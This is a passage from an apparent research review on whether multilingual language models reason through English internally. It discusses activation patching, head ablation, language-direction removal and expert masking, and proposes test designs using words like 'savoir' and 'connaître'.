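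Harper and Ottawa appear together in many news reports, so a model could answer such a question from that association without representing Canada. Experimenters have to exclude these cases first.

### Heads that carry the bridge entity

In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that carry the bridge entity to the position where the model answers. They used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to generate 82,020 two-step questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, which learned mostly from English, and Qwen 2.5 72B, which is stronger in Chinese.

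Each two-step question came with four others. Two asked for a single step ("What is the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?" and "What is the capital of Canada?"), and two left out either Harper's name or his citizenship ("What is the capital of Stephen Harper?"). The experimenters kept a question in a given language only if the model answered both single-step questions correctly in that language and both incomplete questions incorrectly in all five languages. A model that answers "Ottawa" to "What is the capital of Stephen Harper?" may not need to identify Canada as an intermediate step.

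The models often answered incorrectly even when they could recall both facts. Llama 3.1 answered only 30% to 35% of the remaining questions correctly, scoring 35% in both English and Korean. Qwen 2.5 did better in English (41%) than in Spanish (25%). These figures are only roughly comparable because the remaining questions differ by language, but Llama evidently often failed to combine two facts it could recall, even in English, where no translation was needed.

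Each model has 5,120 attention heads. For every head, Kim and colleagues estimated its importance $I$ from how fast the model's error changes when one turns the head's output down slightly. They did this for the question that asks for Canada (first step), for the two-step question, and for the question that names Canada and asks for its capital (second step). With $z$ for standardizing over all heads, the score of head $h$ is

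$$\text{score}(h) = z(I_{\text{first step}}) + z(I_{\text{two steps}}) - z(I_{\text{second step}})$$

A head that carries the bridge should matter when the model has to work out Canada, but not when the question already includes it. In practice, ranking the heads by the two-step term alone gives almost the same order as using all three terms (a rank correlation of 0.96), although the other two terms narrow down which heads score highly in every language.

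The experimenters chose heads that ranked near the top in all five languages as candidates for a general pool. They then took the top 4% of the remaining heads in each language other than English as candidates for a language-specific pool. Finally, they ablated each candidate on its own, replacing its output with an average, and kept only those whose ablation made the right answer less likely.

Language-specific candidates also had to pass a patchscope test. The experimenters copied the state of the head's layer into an English prompt that lists names with descriptions, and kept the head if the model then wrote the bridge entity at least once. For a Korean question about the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country, for example, the model's description began with "Australia". The final pools were small:

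| Pool | Heads in Llama 3.1 70B | Heads in Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| General | 70 | 42 |
| Korean | 8 | 87 |
| Chinese | 11 | 38 |
| Japanese | 31 | 28 |
| Spanish | 9 | 31 |

The language-specific pools barely overlap. The average overlap between two pools (the number of heads in both, divided by the number in either) is 0.017 in Llama and 0.057 in Qwen. In Llama, Japanese shares two heads with Korean and two with Chinese, and no other pools overlap.

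Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that each language has its own circuit alongside the general one. But the procedure produces part of the separation, because it set aside the heads that all five languages share before forming these pools. The patchscope test is also lenient. Requiring success in at least three of five trials left Llama with 1 head for Korean, 0 for Chinese, 13 for Japanese and 0 for Spanish, and Qwen with 49, 8, 4 and 10. And because the test uses the state of a whole layer, it can't show that a particular head carried the bridge. The case for separate circuits is therefore weak in Llama and somewhat stronger in Qwen, mainly for Korean.

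### Removing and amplifying the heads

The evidence for the general pool is stronger. The experimenters replaced the outputs of all its heads with averages and measured the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. It rose by 1.68 to 2.07 in Llama and by 0.84 to 1.15 in Qwen, depending on the language. For Korean questions in Llama, it went from 0.72 to 2.79, which corresponds to a fall in probability from

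$$e^{-0.72} \approx 49\% \quad \text{to} \quad e^{-2.79} \approx 6\%$$

Ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers raised it by at most 0.053. Ablating the general pool had 39 to 89 times as large an effect. The ratios were highest in Qwen because ablating random heads had almost no effect there, although ablating the general pool also had a smaller effect than in Llama.

Random heads are a weak comparison because Kim and colleagues had selected only heads whose ablation hurt the answer. Comparing against heads that matter for recalling single facts would have been a stricter test. Ablating the language-specific pools had smaller effects, 0.08 to 0.33 in Llama and 0.50 to 0.93 in Qwen.

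They also tried the reverse, doubling the output of the general heads, on questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language. This corrected between 36.9% (Spanish) and 51.7% (Japanese) of the wrong answers in Llama, and between 12.0% (Japanese) and 34.8% (Spanish) in Qwen. Doubling the output of random heads corrected 10.2% in Llama and 5.4% in Qwen. Doubling the general heads also made Llama get about 10% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong, and Qwen about 13%.

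Amplification adds no new information about Harper or Canada, so in the rescued cases the information needed for the correct answer must already have been present in the failing run. The general heads also matter in all five languages, which is evidence against the model reasoning separately in each language. It isn't evidence against an English pivot, because shared heads could carry an English representation of the bridge just as easily as a language-free one.

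Two design choices prevent the study from showing which it is. One is that the experimenters left names in English. The Korean question reads "Stephen Harper의 국적의 수도는 무엇입니까?", and even the single-step question about the capital has "Canada" in Latin letters. When they translated the names of people and works and scored the heads again, about 70% of the candidates for the general pool reappeared, so the English names do not explain why shared heads exist. But they did not repeat the ablation or the amplification with translated names.

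The patchscope prompt was also in English, with entries such as "Syria" and "Leonardo DiCaprio". A model that continues this list will write "Australia" whether the copied state holds the English word or a concept not tied to any language.

### When the bridge goes wrong

Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Bridging the Language Gap*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, studied failures of the same kind in Qwen2.5 7B. Asked in English for the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country, the model goes from the United States to Washington. Asked in Italian, it goes to Canada and answers "Toronto". (Toronto is not the capital of Canada, so the Italian run seems to fail at both steps.)

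The experimenters traced the two runs with attribution patching, which uses gradients to quickly estimate the effects of activation patching, and grouped the influential neurons by what they respond to. When they strongly amplified the "America" group in the Italian run and suppressed the "Canada" group, the model answered "Washington". Changing the bridge entity itself changed the answer to match, which is good evidence that the model uses the bridge, at least on this question.

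One neuron that stands for the United States is active on English, Chinese and Arabic questions, and its output weights favor both "USA" and the Chinese 美国. This suggests that the representation is not purely English, since a purely English one would not be expected to favor a Chinese word. But interpreting the neuron through the output matrix has the same weaknesses as the logit lens, and a model trained on plenty of Chinese text might have a representation that suits its two strongest languages without being independent of language.

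Sun and colleagues report that 70% of the ten most important heads are the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic, whereas *Bridge Routing Heads* reports nearly disjoint pools. Most of the difference comes from what the two studies counted. Sun and colleagues compared the most important heads directly, while *Bridge Routing Heads* set aside the common heads and compared the rest. The shared heads in Qwen2.5 7B correspond to the general pool.

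They argue that the model has the facts, but that the same head attends to the "America" neurons in English and the "Canada" neurons in Italian. They therefore retrained only the 40 most important heads, on 2,000 Japanese examples. Accuracy on two-step questions rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in Japanese, from 20.0% to 22.1% in Italian, and from 15.3% to 18.6% on average over eight languages. Accuracy also rose in languages not used in the retraining, which suggests that the retraining improved something the languages share. However, retraining the 100 lowest-ranked heads raised the average by 2.2 points, compared with 3.3 for the top 40, so much of the gain did not depend on which heads were retrained.

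### Repairing an answer with an English state

An experimenter can copy a whole state from a successful English run into the failing run, instead of changing a few neurons. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Can you map it to English?*, using multiple-choice questions about short texts, everyday causes and the endings of stories. These questions require inference but have no single bridge entity to look for.

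On Belebele, the reading test that Qian and Scherrer also used, the model answered 148 questions correctly in English but incorrectly in Italian. Copying the English state at the second-to-last token, after layer 14, corrected 68.9% of them. To test whether the English state was only carrying the letter of the right answer, the experimenters also copied states from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. That corrected about 28%, which is 41.2 percentage points fewer. Most of the correction at this layer therefore depends on the content of the question.

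Ravisankar and colleagues conclude that the model answers non-English questions incorrectly because it does not build an internal state equivalent to the English one. Their evidence is a correlation. The model's states for the English and non-English versions of a question tended to be closer when it answered both correctly than when it answered only the English version correctly. This difference appeared in 30 of 33 comparisons but was statistically significant in only 8.

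This may not show that the model reasons in English, because the donor state differs from the one it replaces in two ways. It comes from an English prompt and from a run that succeeded. A state from a successful French run might repair the Italian answer equally well, but Ravisankar and colleagues didn't test donors in other languages.

Qian and Scherrer's results suggest that it might. Most of their language pairs on Belebele had non-English donors, and patching still repaired most of the failures. They patched the last token, where the model predicts the letter of the answer, so their test of understanding is less direct. Still, their results make it safer to describe what the successful state contributes as "better-formed". Since the answers were letters, neither study tests whether the model converts an answer from English into Italian.

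### Removing what is specific to a language

If a well-formed state is one in which the peculiarities of a language get less in the way, removing those peculiarities should help. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, tested this with ten models and eleven languages. At each layer, they averaged the final-token states for each language $\ell$ and split the average into

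$$m_\ell = a + s_\ell$$

where $a$ is common to all languages and $s_\ell$ lies in a few directions, at right angles to $a$, along which the languages differ. In the middle layers, they subtracted part of what lies along these directions from each state. In later layers, they strengthened the same directions again, so that the model could still answer in the right language.

Average accuracy on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school math problems in each language, rose by 0.5 to 3.5 points in all ten models. Gains were often larger on commonsense questions. In Qwen2.5 7B, for example, accuracy on a test of what pronouns refer to rose from 68.1% to 74.0%. The math problems take several steps, but the models write those steps out, so the scores reflect the written reasoning as well as the internal computation.

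Zhao and colleagues infer that reasoning and language are separable. They also plotted the states of Qwen2.5 7B and found that removal moved the other languages towards English, while English hardly moved. The languages converge because complete removal leaves every average at $a$, but nothing in the method requires English to start near $a$. Since English hardly moved, its own part, $s_{\text{English}}$, must be small, which fits the idea from *Separating Syntax from Language* that English represents meaning in a more neutral way.

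This is also compatible with an English pivot, because removing the part of a state specific to French or Thai would leave an English form intact and perhaps easier to use. But better access to English can't fully explain the result, because one model, a version of Llama 8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, also improved on the English problems, from 79.2% to 84.8%.

Another explanation is that the models improved because they stopped answering in the language of the question. Zhao and colleagues had seen that stronger removal made answers default to English. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, therefore repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 7B with 37 versions of the intervention, and counted how many answers were correct, how many were in the language of the problem, and how many were both:

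| Intervention | Correct | In the problem's language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Version with the highest accuracy | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| Removal of a single direction | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The most accurate version scored three points higher on correct answers but almost nine points lower on answers that were both correct and readable to a speaker of the language. Removing a single direction slightly improved both scores, but Punglia and colleagues chose this intervention based on its results on the same problems, so the gain needs to be confirmed on new ones.

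The researchers got similar gains by changing the prompt instead of the model's internal states. They kept each problem in its original language but wrote the preceding solved examples and the answer cue in English or Chinese. Across nine other languages, accuracy rose by 1.8 points with English and 3.4 with Chinese, while the share of answers in the problem's language fell by 65 and 95 points. The larger gain with Chinese makes it harder to interpret the improvement as a sign of reasoning in English. It suggests that the model does better when it can write in either of its strong languages.

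A switch of output language explains the largest gain in the re-test, but may not explain the original gains. For the same model, Zhao and colleagues reported that accuracy rose by 0.9 points and the share of answers in the right language rose by 4.7 points. They had adjusted the strength of the intervention for each language. Punglia and colleagues used a different procedure and say that their results are not a reinterpretation of the published ones.

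The public code picks the strength that scores best in each language, but Punglia and colleagues could not tell whether the published figures came from that version of the code. If the code picks the strength using the test problems themselves, part of the gain will be due to luck, since a single problem is worth 0.4 points.

The intervention also did not remove all language information from the states. Even after Punglia and colleagues completely removed the language directions, new classifiers trained on the resulting states identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. Because the experiment weakens only some language information, it cannot show how a model would reason without any.

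### Masking the experts of one language

*When Less Language is More* removes directions from a state. In a mixture-of-experts model, one can instead switch off the components that serve one language. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* does this in Qwen3-30B-A3B with experts that the model uses predominantly for a single language, and measures accuracy on MGSM in eight languages. Each language lost its own exclusive experts in the early, middle or late layers:

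| Layers masked | Average accuracy | Answers in the problem's language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 90.9% |
| Early | 73.1% | 92.0% |
| Middle | 83.6% | 90.6% |
| Late | 78.4% | 56.9% |

When the early experts were masked, the model misread the problems. Accuracy fell from 54.8% to 6.8% in Swahili but hardly changed in German, Spanish and French. When the late experts were masked, the model often solved the problem but answered in a different language. Only 3.6% of the answers to French problems were still in French, yet accuracy on them rose slightly. Masking the exclusive experts in the middle layers had almost no effect.

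The result most relevant to the pivot view is that masking the English experts in the middle layers lowered the average accuracy of the other seven languages only from 83.3% to 83.1%. If the model had to convert every problem into English and needed these experts to work on it, accuracy in the other languages should have fallen more.

But the test could hardly have detected an English pivot. The middle layers have few exclusive experts, so masking those experts removes little. More importantly, an expert counts as English only if the model rarely uses it for other languages. If the model converted French and Swahili problems into an English form, it would use the experts that process that form for all three languages, and they would count as shared. The result rules out a separate set of English experts in the middle layers that other languages must go through, but it doesn't show what form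 the problems take in the shared experts.

### Translating in plain sight

Agents, models that carry out a task through a series of tool calls, can openly translate the task into English. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) gave models the same tasks in up to 41 languages and let them choose among five actions: searching, calculating, translating, summarizing and finishing. The experimenters recorded the actions but never ran the tools.

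The models often began by translating, and the reasoning they wrote was almost entirely in Latin characters even when the task was in Hindi or Tamil. To find out whether this matters, Mukherjee and colleagues withdrew the translation tool in one condition and made it the compulsory first action on non-English tasks in another. They measured how similar a model's sequence of actions was for the same task in different languages, over six sets of tasks:

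| Model | Non-English tasks begun by translating | Sets where withdrawal lowered similarity | Sets where compulsion raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 84% | 4 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70% | 4 | 5 |
| Sarvam-M | 43% | 1 | 5 |

Withdrawing translation had the least effect on Sarvam-M, which translated least to begin with. Forcing the models to translate raised similarity in more sets for Gemma and Sarvam-M than for the two models that already translated more often. The experimenters had predicted the effects of forced translation in Llama 4 and Sarvam-M before they ran those models.

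The measured effect of withdrawing the tool depends on correcting for sequence length. Sequences get shorter without the tool, and short sequences resemble each other more by chance, so the uncorrected figures showed higher similarity in all four models. Mukherjee and colleagues corrected for length in two ways, and across all tasks together, only Gemma showed a clear loss of similarity under both corrections.

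They also told Gemma and Sarvam-M to write their reasoning in the language of the task. For tasks in non-Latin scripts, the two models did so less than 1% of the time, so the planned comparison was impossible and they report the manipulation as failed. The result shows that the models strongly tend to write their reasoning in English, but it doesn't show what would happen if they wrote it in another language.

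These results do not establish what happens inside a forward pass. The experiment measures whether a model follows the same reasoning steps in two languages, and it can do so and still reach a wrong answer. The model also writes the translation out and then reads it as input, like a written chain of thought. This could help even a model with language-free concepts, because it may read English more accurately than Hindi. And if a model already converted Hindi into English in its middle layers without loss, writing out the translation would help it little.

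## Which experiments could tell the views apart

Many of the experiments so far came out as two or even all three of the views would predict. This table sets out what each view leads us to expect from six kinds of test:

| Test | English pivot | Language-free concepts | Shared space leaning towards English | Separates the views? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout of the middle layers | English words lead | English words may lead, as a by-product of the output matrix | English words lead because they lie nearest | No |
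| Concept swap | The new concept appears in the output language | The same | The same | No |
| Mean patching | Works, because the donors share an English form | Works, because the donors share a concept | Works, because the donors lie close together | No |
| Steering with English-derived vectors | English vectors work best | Vectors from all languages work equally well | English vectors work best | Only the language-free view from the others |
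| Removal of English-specific directions | French-to-Chinese translation breaks down | No more harm than removing another language's directions | Some extra loss at most | Yes, with a matched control |
| Changed training mix | The pivot moves to the new main language | No language gains an advantage | The lean moves to the new main language | Only the language-free view from the others |

Concept swaps and mean patching are evidence against separate concepts for each language, but they don't distinguish a shared English form from a language-free concept, because averaging would preserve either one equally well. The prediction about steering holds only if the vectors being compared are equally long and equally accurate, and *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* did not ensure this.

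Wendler and colleagues recommended changing the training mix and trying tokenizers less geared to English. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained on English alone with models trained on English and one other language. It aligns the two models' representations, then checks where they place English concepts not used in the alignment. In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed from the English-only models more than English-only models with different random seeds differed from each other.

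A second language therefore changes how a model arranges English concepts. This fits better with a shared space shaped by the whole training mix than with concepts that are independent of any language. But the result only concerns where concepts sit in that space, and a model could use English as a pivot whether or not French had slightly shifted its English concepts.

### Four grades of evidence

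The tests also differ in how much a positive result would prove. From weakest to strongest, an experiment can show that:

1. English can be read from the state, as when the logit lens gives "flower" in the middle layers of Llama 2.
2. The state transfers between languages, as when a state from a German-to-Italian prompt makes the model write the Chinese word for "book".
3. The computation fails without the state, as when Llama 3.1 lost most of its confidence in the right answer to two-step questions after Kim and colleagues ablated the heads that carry the bridge entity.
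4. The computation fails without the English part of the state in particular.

Only evidence of the last grade would establish that a model depends on English, and none of the experiments described so far provides it. The experiment that masked the English experts of a mixture-of-experts model came closest in design, but it would have missed any English form that several languages share.

Removing English directions is not enough by itself, because removing anything from a state can do damage. Suppose that French-to-Chinese accuracy falls from 90% to 60% when an experimenter removes ten English directions. If removing ten German directions also lowers it to 60%, English has no special role. The relevant figure is the difference between the two removals:

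$$D = A_{\text{German removed}} - A_{\text{English removed}}$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of French-to-Chinese translation. The pivot view predicts a large positive $D$, and the language-free view predicts a value near zero. For a fair comparison, both removals should cover the same layers and the same number of directions, and take away a similar share of the state's length. The experimenter should also confirm that each removal works, for example by checking that it makes the model worse at writing the language in question.

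Random directions are too weak a control. Punglia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize the language of a state, then removed ten language directions from the states. In three of their four models, the classifiers' accuracy fell to between 24% and 36%, while removing ten random directions left it at 100%. But accuracy also fell substantially when they removed the directions along which the states varied most, chosen without using language labels.

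Even a matched removal can miss a pivot. Experimenters usually find the English directions by comparing average states for texts in different languages. If the model puts French text into an English form $\bar e$ and keeps only a trace of the French, the comparison gives

$$(\bar e + z_{\text{English}}) - (\bar e + z_{\text{French}}) = z_{\text{English}} - z_{\text{French}}$$

The English form cancels out, so the removal leaves it in place, and $D$ can be close to zero even in a model that depends completely on English. A test could avoid this problem by looking for an effect of English on the content itself. Words whose meanings English merges, confuses or lacks can show such an effect. The tests described below are proposals, because no published study appears to have tested these words inside a model in this way.

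### One English verb for two French ones

English "know" covers both French "savoir" (to know a fact) and "connaître" (to know a person or place). Chinese also makes the distinction, with 知道 for facts and 认识 for people. If a model translating French into Chinese first converts "savoir" internally to English "know", it loses the information it needs to choose between the Chinese verbs.

The experiment could run as follows:

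1. Two donor prompts ask for a Chinese translation from French. They are identical except that one ends with "savoir" and the other with "connaître".
2. The receiving prompt asks for the Chinese translation of an unrelated German word, such as "Haus" ("house").
3. The experimenter finds the first layer at which the logit lens gives "know" at the final quotation mark of the donor prompts, and copies the state there into the receiving run.
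4. The experimenter compares the probabilities of the two Chinese verbs.

With each probability taken as a share of the total for the two verbs, the score is

$$S = P(\text{知道} \mid \text{savoir}) - P(\text{知道} \mid \text{connaître})$$

$S$ is 1 for a model that fully distinguishes the verbs. On the pivot view, $S$ should be near 0, because both French verbs have become "know" and the later layers must produce the same Chinese verb for both. On the language-free view, $S$ should be about as high as in normal translation. On the shared-space view, it should be above 0 but lower than for distinctions that English also makes.

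A low score could also mean that the patch blurs all fine distinctions, so the experiment also needs a pair of words that English keeps separate but another language merges. Spanish uses "dedo" for both fingers and toes, while French, English and Chinese each have two words. An English pivot would blur the two verbs but keep "doigt" ("finger") and "orteil" ("toe") apart, whereas a Spanish pivot would do the reverse. This comparison serves the same purpose as the matched removal of German directions.

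The much simpler test of asking the model for a translation and checking its choice of verb can't rule out an English intermediate step, because attention lets later layers go back to the French word. A model could pass through "know" and still recover the distinction. *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation* (2023) reports a similar effect when the intermediate English is written out. Czech and Polish past-tense verbs can mark the speaker's gender, which English verbs do not. Given both the Czech original and an English translation, the model gave all the Polish verbs in the paper's example the right gender. Copying the state into a prompt about a house prevents the model from going back to the French verb, because the receiving prompt doesn't contain it.

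Whole sentences would also make the test too easy, because context can restore a distinction that English drops. "Je connais Marie" becomes "I know Marie" in English, and the name alone suggests 认识. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a study of translation into many languages, finds that a feature missing from one translation can reappear in the next, especially when the first and third languages use it in similar ways. The best test words are therefore single content words without a revealing context. Prepositions would be a poor choice because Harrasse and colleagues found that their models predicted English prepositions with language-specific features in every training mix.

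A high score would rule out a pivot through the English word "know", but a defender of the pivot view could reply that the model might represent two English senses of "know" and match each French verb to the right one. English speakers understand that knowing Marie differs from knowing the date, and English training text contains many examples of both uses. A low score would be harder to explain away, provided that the model distinguished fingers from toes in the same test.

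### English words with two meanings

English also uses the same word for some unrelated concepts. *Comparable Corpora* (2025) gives "bank" as an example of why translating an English word list into other languages can go wrong, because French needs "banque" for the money sense and "rive" for the river sense. If a model pivoted through the English word, it could turn "rive" into "bank" and then into 银行, the Chinese word for a financial bank.

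The sign of a pivot would be a higher probability of 银行 after "rive" than after a comparable word without the ambiguity, such as "colline" ("hill"):

$$L = P(\text{银行} \mid \text{rive}) - P(\text{银行} \mid \text{colline})$$

Rivers and money rarely occur together, so a language-free concept of a riverbank should give a value near zero. A shared space that leans towards English might give a small positive value, if sharing the word "bank" has drawn the two concepts closer together.

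Mean patching cannot separate the views when applied to ordinary words, but it is informative for words whose English translation is ambiguous. Körner and colleagues found that averaging over languages removed a second meaning that only the input word had. For example, Spanish "mañana" means both "morning" and "tomorrow", and averaging changed the English translation from "morning" to "tomorrow". A test for English would use words that are unambiguous in every donor language but ambiguous in English, such as French "rive", German "Ufer" and Polish "brzeg", which all translate as "bank". If the model processes each of them through the English word, all the donors acquire the money sense and averaging cannot remove it.

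Systems that actually translate through English are known to make this kind of mistake. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) notes that image generators usually translate non-English prompts into English first, and that a word with one meaning can become ambiguous in translation. An experimenter could measure how large an effect a complete English pivot would have by having the language model write the English word, then translate that word into Chinese without any other context.

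The test needs words whose meanings have different translations. *One Homonym per Translation* (2019) proposes that unrelated meanings of a word never share a translation. Italian, for instance, has "iarda" for the unit of length called a yard and "cortile" or "giardino" for the yard beside a house. Related meanings often do share a translation, so words with related meanings would make poor test items. *Crosslingual Transfer Learning for Low-Resource Languages Based on Multilingual Colexification Graphs* (2023) offers a way to find candidates, since its graphs link concepts that a language expresses with the same word. Many of these links involve only part of a word, so someone would have to check them by hand.

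Some evidence comes from what models write. In *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026) took the 100 English words with the most meanings in the WordNet dictionary and had GPT-4o translate each into nine languages. They asked 16 models, in the language of each translated word, for exactly five of its meanings, with three examples of each. Another model checked the meanings against dictionary entries.

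Between 20% (Apertus 70B) and 41% (Llama 3.1 8B) of the meanings were invalid. For example, one model used the French word "cravate", which means necktie, for the ties that hold trees together, because English "tie" can mean both. About 70% of the invalid meanings appeared in English dictionaries.

These results suggest that English influences what models take foreign words to mean, but they are weak evidence of a pivot. The task forces a model to invent meanings when a word has fewer than five. An invented meaning can easily match an English one by chance when the English word has many meanings, and there is no comparison with the dictionaries of a third language. The judge agreed with native speakers on only 77% of meanings. A model could also have learned an English-like use of "cravate" from poorly translated French text, without using any English form when it answers.

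### Concepts without an English word

In *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) studied Korean and English emotion adjectives that have no single-word equivalent in the other language. They used models trained only on these two languages. They put each word into a sentence meaning "I am X" and measured how similar its vector was to the vector of its nearest neighbor in the other language. They compared 19 Korean and 27 English words that lack an equivalent with words that have one, and repeated the comparison in 4,000 versions of the vector space for each direction.

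The words without an equivalent had weaker neighbors in 94% of the versions for Korean and 97% for English. A simple classifier that used this difference to tell the two groups of words apart scored 0.81 for Korean and 0.76 for English, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

If the models had replaced each Korean word with the nearest English one, Korean words without an English equivalent should have been as close to English as other Korean words. They were not, which counts against this kind of replacement in the layers that Jung and colleagues examined. But the ten sets of vectors in their main analysis came from the first layer, the last layers or a separate embedding model, and the English pivot is supposed to operate in the middle layers. The study also did not change any internal states to test what the models use.

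One experiment could use the German word "übermorgen" ("the day after tomorrow"), which has a one-word equivalent in Chinese, 后天, but only a phrase in modern English. The experimenter would copy, or "patch", the middle-layer state for "übermorgen" from one prompt into another that asks for Chinese. The model should often answer 明天 ("tomorrow") if it can hold only what an English word expresses, and 后天 if it holds a language-free concept. Comparison words that do have a one-word English equivalent should be about as common as "übermorgen", because Körner and colleagues found that patching works less well for the rarest words, whether or not English has a name for the concept.

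This test is weaker than the one with "savoir" and "connaître", because English can express in a phrase what it has no single word for. A model with an English pivot could represent "the day after tomorrow" as easily as "tomorrow". A wrong answer would be evidence for a pivot through single words, but a right answer would not rule out a pivot through phrases.

### Traps in patching and their remedies

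All of these tests rely on patching or removal, which can mislead, for example by putting the model into a state that no real text would produce. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They either added random noise to the landmark's name or replaced it with another, such as the Colosseum. On 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the importance of the MLPs around layer 16, but the peak was hardly visible when they replaced the name. It was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they patched together.

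There are signs that adding noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms. Replacing words is safer because both prompts are then ordinary text, and the proposed test with "savoir" and "connaître" uses this method. When an experiment needs an average state, the experimenter can at least rescale it to the usual length of a state, as *Language Defaults Before Content* did.

Removing a component may have no visible effect if a backup takes over. For example, a model may have both an English and a direct route to 知道. If either route is enough, removing one changes nothing, but restoring either one in a run where both have failed brings back the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate. If the model needs both routes, as in an AND gate, removing one spoils the answer and restoring only one does not bring it back. Experimenters who only remove or only restore components will therefore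 miss some of them.

The remedy is to remove states from a successful run and also restore them in a failing one. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe path patching, which lets a change reach only one chosen later component. The other components cannot compensate because they still receive their original input.

Something similar happens in agents that translate openly. When Mukherjee and colleagues withdrew the translation tool, Gemma searched and calculated more, while Qwen3 and Llama 4 summarized more. Removing the English step changed the rest of the procedure too, and comparing results alone would not reveal this.

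The position of a patch matters because a model can keep copies of the same information at several tokens. This may be why Körner and colleagues saw no gain from donor prompts in the same two languages as the receiving prompt. The researchers suggest that the patch did not completely overwrite the original word. An experimenter can reduce this problem by patching every token of the word and repeating the test at the final position and at several layers.

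The choice of measure can also change the result. Zhang and Nanda point out that probabilities can fail to show components that work against the right answer. If its probability is already close to zero, it cannot fall much further, however harmful the component is. They recommend the difference between the scores of two answers before the softmax, which for the two Chinese verbs is

$$z_{\text{知道}} - z_{\text{认识}}$$

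This difference also cancels out anything that raises both verbs equally, such as a stronger signal for Chinese. But the difference could look normal even if the model answered "know" in English, so the experimenter should also record the full answers.

### Directions that create an effect

An experimenter might search by computer for the English part of a state, looking for the direction that changes the answer most when patched. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this search can return a direction the model does not normally use, which the paper calls an interpretability illusion.

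Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$. It first computes three numbers and then combines them:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third does the work. Now take a receiving run with input 1, where $h = (1, 0, 1)$, and a donor run with input 5, where $h = (5, 0, 5)$. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two numbers gives

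$$h = (3,\ 2,\ 1), \qquad y = 0 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1 = 5$$

The difference in the useless first number has switched on the second, which is never active in a normal run, and the output now matches the donor run's. This match could be mistaken for evidence that the patch found where the network stores its input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a store, John gives away some milk, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. They searched for a direction that carries the order of the names, once inside an MLP that plays little part in the task and once in the residual stream. They then measured how far a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model now preferred the wrong name on average:

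| What they patched | Inside the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction from the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that has no downstream effect | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Inside the MLP, most of the effect disappeared when they removed a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Patching the whole MLP state even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, the three patches had similar effects. (There, "no downstream effect" refers only to the three attention heads that do most to copy the name.)

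Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that these are ordinary facts about how networks represent information. They applied the same check to the third number in the small network, which alone carries the input to the output. Removing the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output left only 20% of the effect, so patching from input 5 into input 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5. The check can therefore reject a correct explanation. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching the MLP direction made the model choose the other name in at most 4.2% of cases.

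Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the point about small numbers. Several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that shifts the preference by nearly half matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. The objection to their check is stronger, and it means failing the check does not prove a direction is spurious. But both sides' results suggest caution about a direction when the only evidence for it is that patching it changes the answer.

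The residual stream is the safest place to search for an English direction, as Makelov and colleagues advise, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position passes through it. The experimenter should compare the direction's effect with that of the whole state and test the direction on words and languages not used in the search. They should also run the same search for a German direction, because a flexible search may find some direction that disrupts French-to-Chinese translation whatever language it is supposed to represent.
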